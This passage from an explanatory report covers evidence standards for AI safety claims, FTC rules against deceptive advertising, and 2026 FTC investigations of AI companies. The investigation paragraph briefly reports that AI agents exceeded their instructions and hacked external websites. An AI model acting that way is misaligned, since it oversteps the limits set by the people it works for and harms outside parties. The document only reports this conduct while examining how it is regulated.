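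Kelly and colleagues think causal claims should be stronger when an independent party has confirmed that the registration was complete and came before data collection, and stronger still when others have repeated the analysis or the trial. They also ask for disclosure when an AI company supports a study of its own product. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research, but these particular requirements are long-standing practice in medicine.

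### When the claim appears in an advertisement

In the United States, a safety claim used to sell a product also has to satisfy consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy it set out in the 1980s, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and on what experts in the field would require. For claims about health or safety, the FTC generally expects competent and reliable scientific evidence, and an advertiser who cites tests must have at least those tests.

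The FTC also considers what a reasonable consumer would take an advertisement to mean, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive. "Crises on our platform fell by 68%" would be true of the distress feature. Most people would probably take it to mean that the feature made users much safer, but the relevant evidence for that is the treatment policy estimate, an 11% reduction that chance could explain. A footnote about people who left would be unlikely to correct that impression. It is hard to say how a court would treat such a claim, because the rules concern evidence in general and don't refer to estimands. Still, a developer whose registered primary estimand matches the ordinary meaning of its advertisement would be in a much better position than one that chose its estimate afterwards.

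The FTC is now examining AI developers, though mainly over other matters. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Companies had disclosed in the preceding months that AI agents exceeded their instructions and hacked external websites. In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about potential consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

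*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company. They cover security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies as well as marketing materials, and the agency has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The demands are requests for information, not findings that either company broke the law. Nothing in the press reports suggests that the FTC is asking how anyone analysed a trial.

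An earlier inquiry came closer to that subject. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot makers to explain how they measure, test and monitor their products, for a study of their effects on children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). If a company answered such an order with on-platform incident counts, the agency would have to ask separately what happened to the children who left.
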